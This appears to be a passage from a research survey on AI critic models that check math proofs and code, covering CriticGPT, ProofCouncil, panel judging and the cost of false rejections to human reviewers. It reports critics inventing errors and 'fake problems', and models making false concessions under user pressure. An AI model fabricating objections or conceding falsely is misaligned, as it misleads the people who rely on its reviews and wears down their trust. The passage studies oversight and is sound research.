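The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with each of three models, but it wasn't compared with a version that lacked the review step. The evidence about the critic consists of informal observations that it seldom missed critical errors, that the critical errors it reported almost always needed some revision, and that some of the gaps it reported were barely more than trivial statements. This sounds more like over-strictness than fabrication, although nobody counted the cases.

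### Putting the witness before a panel

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, combined a witness requirement with review by other models. Eight models wrote math questions, answered one another's, and criticized the answers. A critic that rejected an answer had to submit a specific claim with a witness that a judge could check by reading a short excerpt. The critic and the answering model could then debate the claim for up to five turns each. The other six models judged the claim, and a human with a graduate degree decided if they were not unanimous.

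The judges chose from several outcomes, three of which count as rejecting the critic's claim: the error does not exist, the complaint is true but minor, or the answer is flawed but not in the way the critic claimed.

Critics claimed errors in 618 of 1,819 answers. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of these claims and unanimously rejected 10, and most of the rest went to humans. Judging by the final tallies, 25 claims (4%) failed. The 4% is a share of claims, not of correct answers, and it includes all three kinds of failed claim, so it is not a false-rejection rate.

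The 4% is also low for reasons largely unrelated to the panel. Some of the answers came from weak models, so critics had plenty of real errors to find. Each critic could review and revise its critique up to five times before submitting it.

The panel could have upheld fabricated errors without anyone noticing. Humans saw only the claims on which the models disagreed, so a false claim that convinced all six judges counted as a real error. The judges were also told to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation of the claim. Apostolakis and colleagues found that models can make false concessions when a student insists that correct work is wrong. As an outside check, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which agreed with the critics' assessments between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on the critic, so the critics may have made more false claims than the panel caught.

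The protocol also upholds a critique that mixes one real error with invented ones. The witness then supports the verdict, but the reader still gets the invented errors.

If a critic cannot produce a convincing witness, the answer stands. This rule protects correct work from unsupported suspicion, but it also lets a flawed answer pass when no critic can say exactly what is wrong. The agent in the 21-proof study instead rejects any proof it cannot fully verify.

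### Checking a proof in pieces

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tries to make objections more accurate by giving the critic less to read at once. A model first rewrites the proof into components, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The critic then checks one component at a time, assuming that any other component it relies on is correct. A final model, the calibrator, decides which objections to keep under a stated standard of strictness. Because the rewriting can introduce mistakes, an optional loop compares the result with the original and repairs any differences.

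On Hard2Verify, the researchers ran the method eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. Under this rule, more runs can add false flags but never remove them. The method still produced 28% fewer false flags per proof than eight runs of direct prompting.

Reducing false flags does not necessarily reduce false rejections, because a single false flag is enough to reject a valid proof. When the researchers scored whole proofs, their method caught more of the flawed ones than direct prompting did, but its rejections were not consistently more reliable.

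They also tested the method with GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. The critic had to quote the passage it objected to and explain the fault, and another model compared its objections with the referees'. In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors and direct prompting found 54%, with almost the same precision (77% and 76%). These percentages imply about five unmatched objections for the new method and four for direct prompting, so checking in pieces found more real errors here but didn't reduce the number of apparently false ones. Some unmatched objections may be real errors that the referees missed.

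### Which check catches which objection

The four critiques of the quadratic show what a simple check can settle. Text matching checks whether the critic's quotation appears in the solution. Recomputation tests the disputed mathematics by hand or with a computer algebra program.

| Objection | Text matching | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| "Step 2 says that (x − 3)² = −4" | Refutes it, because no step contains this equation | Refutes it only if the check uses the original step |
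| "The right side should be 14" | Cannot settle it | Refutes it, because (5 − 3)² = 4 |
| "The term −6x has disappeared", so step 2 is invalid | Cannot settle it | Refutes it, because (x − 3)² − 4 = x² − 6x + 5 |
| "Step 3 does not explain the ±" | Confirms that the line is missing | Finds no false algebra |

Text matching is the easiest way to guard against misquotations. In the benchmark for the pseudo-formal method, a program confirmed that every excerpt attached to a referee's error occurs word for word in the proof. A system could run the same program on a critic's quotations before anyone checked the mathematics. The program would have to allow for harmless differences in notation, and it would not catch a critic that quotes a step accurately but misinterprets it.

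Recomputation catches false algebra and wrong program traces, but it has to start from the original text. If the checker works from the critic's misquoted version of step 2, it will confirm that no real number squares to −4 and uphold the false error claim. The agent in the 21-proof study avoids this by keeping the original sentence available during the second pass. An advanced proof may have no calculation to repeat, in which case the checker has to judge an inference. If it is the same model as the critic, it may make the same mistake.

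Voting and second opinions can help with any of the four objections, but only if the separate judgments don't share the same errors. A trained meta-verifier, like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, has the same limitation.

None of these checks can settle whether an objection is too strict. To decide that, the checker needs a stated standard, such as the one given to the calibrator, or the conventions of the field. When the agent in the 21-proof study received the reference solution and the initial conditions of the problem about the linear group, it verified the proof it had rejected.

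## What fabricated errors cost the people who rely on critiques

When a critique reports an error that isn't there, the reader has to spend time checking it. If they believe it without checking, they mark correct work wrong. Someone who has checked many baseless objections may start to ignore all objections, including those that point to real errors.

### What reaches the human reader

Suppose a mathematician has 100 model-written proofs, 80 of them valid, and reads only those that a critic rejects. On VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 78.9% of valid proofs and rejects 73.3% of invalid ones. At those rates it would reject 80 × 0.211 ≈ 17 valid proofs and 20 × 0.733 ≈ 15 invalid ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. The table repeats the calculation for a batch with 20 valid proofs.

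| | 80 valid, 20 invalid | 20 valid, 80 invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs rejected | 17 | 4 |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 15 | 59 |
| Share of rejections that are unfounded | 53.5% | 6.7% |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 5 | 21 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are invalid | 7.8% | 57.5% |

The critic's accuracy is the same in both batches. When most proofs are invalid, it simply has fewer valid ones to reject by mistake and more invalid ones to reject rightly. If v is the share of valid proofs, the unfounded share of the rejections is

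0.211v / (0.211v + 0.733(1 − v)),

which reaches one half at v ≈ 0.78. If 95 of the 100 proofs were valid, about 85% of the rejections would be unfounded. With mostly invalid proofs the problem is in the other pile, because more than half of the accepted proofs are invalid and the mathematician never reads them.

An ordinary batch would probably produce fewer false rejections, since VerifierBench is weighted toward proofs that are hard to judge. If Kong and colleagues' sorting is right, nearly all of the 17 false rejections would be over-strict objections rather than fabricated errors, so the mathematician would mostly be deciding whether an omitted line matters and would rarely have to redo bad algebra.

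Some of the 15 right rejections are not useful either. GPT-5.5-xhigh's score on invalid proofs fell by 18.2 points when Kong and colleagues also scored its reasons. Since bad reasons lower the score by at most half a point per proof, this suggests that its reasons were faulty or incomplete for at least 36% of all the invalid proofs. In the batch of 100, that is at least seven of the 15 rejections. At most about seven of the 32 critiques would then describe the errors as fully and correctly as the experts did.

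A more lenient critic would send the mathematician fewer false alarms. At its VerifierBench rates, Claude Opus 4.8 would reject only three of the 80 valid proofs, but it would also catch only eight of the 20 invalid ones. Choosing GPT-5.5-xhigh instead would mean reading about 21 more critiques, about 14 of them false alarms, to catch seven more invalid proofs. The extra reading is worthwhile if an undetected error would end up in a published theorem, but not if the proofs are practice exercises.

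### Time, lost proofs and lost trust

The experts who annotated Hard2Verify took about 90 minutes to grade each solution. If checking a named objection took 20 minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, checking the 17 false rejections would take a little under six hours. If the mathematician had to work through the entire proof to dismiss each objection, it would take more than 25 hours. Reading all 32 rejected proofs in full would take 48 hours, compared with 150 for the whole batch. A critic can therefore be wrong in about half of its rejections and still save a lot of time, provided that the mathematician can tolerate the five invalid proofs it accepts.

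Correct work is lost only when nobody catches the false rejection. A system that discards every rejected proof would lose all 17 valid ones. If a mathematician reviews the rejections and upholds a false one with probability a, the expected loss is 17a, or 1.7 proofs for a = 0.1. The value of a has to come from experiments on people.

When a critic's verdicts train another model with GRPO, a valid proof that the critic wrongly rejects gets a negative advantage if the critic accepts others in the same group, so training makes that proof less likely. Elasky and colleagues therefore understate the harm when they argue that rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A critic that always objected to the same valid style of argument could teach the model to avoid it.

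Lost trust is harder to put a number on. Let q be the share of objections that are real, c the cost of checking one, and L the cost of missing a real error. Checking is worthwhile when

qL > c.

In the batch with 80 valid proofs, q is about 0.46, so the mathematician should keep checking as long as missing an error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as doing a check. With 95 valid proofs, the threshold rises to about 6.5. Eventually it becomes reasonable to stop reading the critiques, and the real errors they point out then go unnoticed.

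People may also stop reading critiques too early, or fail to start again. A mathematician who learned to skip critiques while working through a batch of mostly valid proofs, and then received the batch with 80 invalid ones, would miss 59 correct warnings. All of this is based on arithmetic and does not show that mathematicians behave this way.

### Human reviewers who worked with a critic

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on whether model critiques help people find flaws. Paid labelers read summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as what a story's setting was, and listed as many flaws as they could find. Half worked alone. The other half also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, each with the model's estimate of the critique's helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a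 click.

Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw that their writers had tried to hide. Labelers with the critiques found it 45% of the time and labelers without them 27% of the time, and the critiques did not noticeably change how long they took. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed by labelers with critiques to be real, and 73% of those listed by labelers without them.

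The critic may have done some harm despite the similar percentages, because labelers with help listed more flaws in total. They listed an average of 0.96 valid flaws per summary, compared with 0.62 without help. Combined with the percentages, this implies that the number of invalid flaws also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary. The help was still a net benefit, because labelers gained about two valid flaws for each extra invalid one.

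The critiques also made people judge more harshly. Labelers found fault with 78% of model-written summaries when they saw critiques and 54% when they didn't, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with critiques. Some of that drop must reflect real flaws that people had overlooked. Some of it could come from false objections, since Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that labelers may sometimes have accepted invalid critiques. The summaries with hidden flaws can't show how often false objections lead people to reject good work, because all of them had flaws.

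Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to quote parts of a program and comment on what is wrong with them. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python who also produced training data for ChatGPT. They took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code. In the assisted condition, they started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

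Other contractors then compared critiques of the same program without knowing who had written them. Their questionnaire asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each critique contained at least one "nitpick" and at least one "fake problem", which is the paper's term for a fabricated error. McAleese and colleagues show the resulting rates in a chart:

- Critiques by people working alone had the fewest invented bugs and nitpicks, by a wide margin.
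- Critiques by people working with CriticGPT had more than that, but fewer than CriticGPT's own.
- CriticGPT had fewer than ordinary ChatGPT, which had the most. McAleese and colleagues still call CriticGPT's absolute rate "quite high".

The contractors often deleted the critic's comments, but their finished critiques still contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than those by people who had no critic. This suggests that they missed some of CriticGPT's false objections. In its announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI said that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing such hallucinations, but it did not say how often.

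Raters seem not to have penalized invented bugs heavily. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those by unassisted people in 62.8% of comparisons. Human-critic teams invented fewer bugs, but raters preferred their critiques over the same baseline no more often, in 60.4% of comparisons. Raters may value thoroughness enough to forgive a false alarm, or they may not have recognized some of the invented bugs, in which case the rates in the chart are too low.

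CriticGPT also shows that an operator can choose how many false alarms to accept. At each input, the system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + k × number of quoted passages,

where the reward model predicts human ratings and k is a setting. A larger k favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues say that they do not know which balance would be best for training, and the answer depends on how well the reviewers filter what they read.

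In another test, CriticGPT reviewed mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor rated the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases gave it a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time.

So even when CriticGPT flagged a problem, about three-quarters of the reviews did not lead to a much lower rating. This resembles the triage example with mostly valid proofs, although many of the flagged problems may have been real but minor. The 24% may also include cases where a contractor lowered the rating because they believed a false critique, since nobody had an independent answer key.

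In one experiment with an answer key, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, together with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the bugs that the critic, an early version, missed. False objections to the working solution could also have contributed, but the published results don't separate the two causes.

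None of these experiments measures how often a grader accepts a false objection to a mathematical proof. A reviewer can compare a summary with its passage, and most of the contractors could run the code, but nobody can run a proof written in ordinary language, so graders might accept more false objections. Experts who know the subject well might just as well be more skeptical than contractors working with unfamiliar libraries. The rate matters for training as well as grading, because DeepSeek's annotators saw a critic's comments while scoring proofs.

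A suitable experiment would give graders correct and flawed proofs, each with a real objection, a fabricated one, an over-strict one or none. It would record the graders' verdicts, their reasons and the time they took. Recchia and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on helping people judge AI output had mostly scored the verdict and paid much less attention to whether judges found the real problem. A study that scores only the verdict would count it as a success when a grader rejects a flawed proof because of an invented error.

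### False alarms in research work

In ProofCouncil, an agent for open research problems, the reader of a critique is another model (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, *ProofCouncil*, 2026). An author writes and revises a proof, and a critic reviews each version, both running on GPT-5.5-Pro. The agent can stop early only if the author declares the proof ready, the critic accepts it, and a fresh critic with no memory of earlier rounds accepts it too. Otherwise it continues until it runs out of rounds, money or time.

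They entered it in the second round of FirstProof, a set of ten research problems with no public solutions. On the third problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, but the expert referees judged the submitted solution correct up to minor revisions.

The agent's work went to the referees despite this false rejection, so ProofCouncil did not lose the solution. A pipeline that keeps only accepted proofs would have discarded it. The rejection probably added computing time, since the agent had no way to stop early. The FirstProof run averaged about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5-Pro cost about $12.

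The case is weaker evidence than it appears because the referees graded only the submitted version. The earlier rejections may have been right, and the author may have needed them to reach a correct proof. Schmitt and colleagues also don't describe the critic's objections, which could have been fabricated, over-strict or about the same minor points the referees wanted revised.

A more lenient critic would have accepted flawed solutions to other problems. On the tenth problem, the critic with a memory of earlier rounds accepted seven intermediate versions that the fresh critic rejected. The referees later found the submission incomplete. Schmitt and colleagues report that the critic helped stop incorrect solutions on almost all of the problems.

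In *Theorist Toolbox*, an economic theorist describes using one model to propose results about incentives in university grading and Codex to try to refute them. The theorist then decided which refutations to believe. Codex produced "a substantial fraction of false positives", and the theorist could tell them from valid objections only by checking the algebra. The theorist's rule was to treat every objection as a possible error that still needed checking.

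The effort was worthwhile in this case because it overturned three claims that the theorist had initially believed, including one that a proposed payment scheme would balance its budget. Codex refuted another with a counterexample involving two students and two courses. The account covers only one person and one problem, and it doesn't include a count of the false alarms or the hours they took. According to the draft, its mathematics is unverified.

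The theorist also suggests sorting objections by whether they give a concrete counterexample or identify a specific step that does not follow, as real catches tend to do. This helps in deciding what to read first, but an objection can pass the test without finding a real error. "The right side should be 14" identifies a specific step and is false. And if a valid proof leaves a standard assumption unstated, a critic can find a genuine counterexample to its literal wording.

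### When a named error is easier to check

The case for giving people critiques depends on the idea that checking a reported error takes less work than finding one. Saunders and colleagues illustrated this with a bug in a program, and Shao and colleagues relied on the same idea when they used a meta-verifier to label proofs.

For some tasks, a critique is clearly easier to check than the answer it criticizes. In one of Saunders and colleagues' synthetic tests, a model assigns true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a long list is true. One clause requires that g is false, f is true, or a is true. Suppose the model's answer makes g true and both f and a false. If a critique names this clause, the reader can confirm the error by looking up three values instead of checking the whole list. The reader could dismiss a false complaint about another clause just as quickly. But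 this doesn't test whether critiques are easier to check in general, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where they are.

The same is true of the quadratic. If a solution to x² − 6x + 5 = 0 gives −1 as a root, the reader can substitute it and get 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 instead of 0, which confirms the error. The reader can refute the false claim that the right side "should be 14" just as quickly.

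Proofs are different because a fabricated error can take longer to refute than a real one takes to confirm. Many objections to proofs claim that a step does not follow. A counterexample can quickly confirm such an objection if it is right, but to refute a wrong one, the reader has to supply the missing argument. For example, a reader refuting the false claim that closed intervals do not generate the Borel σ-algebra has to construct the open intervals from closed ones. That is routine for a specialist, but supplying the argument for a step in a research proof may be as hard as proving the step from scratch. A reader who tries and fails still doesn't know whether the step is false or just difficult.

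Readers who know where to look may still be unable to judge how serious a fault is. On the eighth FirstProof problem, ProofCouncil's critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later had GPT-5.5-Pro review the proof in stages. On its own, the model partly identified the weak passage but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it asked for major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it finally agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved. This was a single test, and of a model rather than a person, but a human reader without the reference solution would face the same difficulty.

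Contractors in the CriticGPT study agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about other qualities, such as whether it contained nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues had people insert bugs into the code partly because contractors may struggle to check obscure claims in a critique. In one of their printed examples, a CriticGPT comment on an encryption program is that it ignores an authentication tag, which a reader can confirm from the code. Another comment is that the program imports a library under the wrong name, which a reader can judge only by looking up the library's conventions. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which.

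Even an easy check helps only if the reader does it. Elasky and colleagues compared model judges that received only the proposer's output with judges that also received a critic's. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic reduced wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 points and left wrong rejections roughly unchanged. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

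In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. Judges checked the answer tens of percentage points less often after a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. The critic was also no more accurate than the judge in these pairings, so the study can't show whether the drop in checking or the critic's limited accuracy mattered more. Letting the debaters rebut each other didn't measurably change the judges' accuracy in any pairing. A defender's reply to a false objection therefore seems to be a poor substitute for a judge who checks the objection, at least when the judge is a model.
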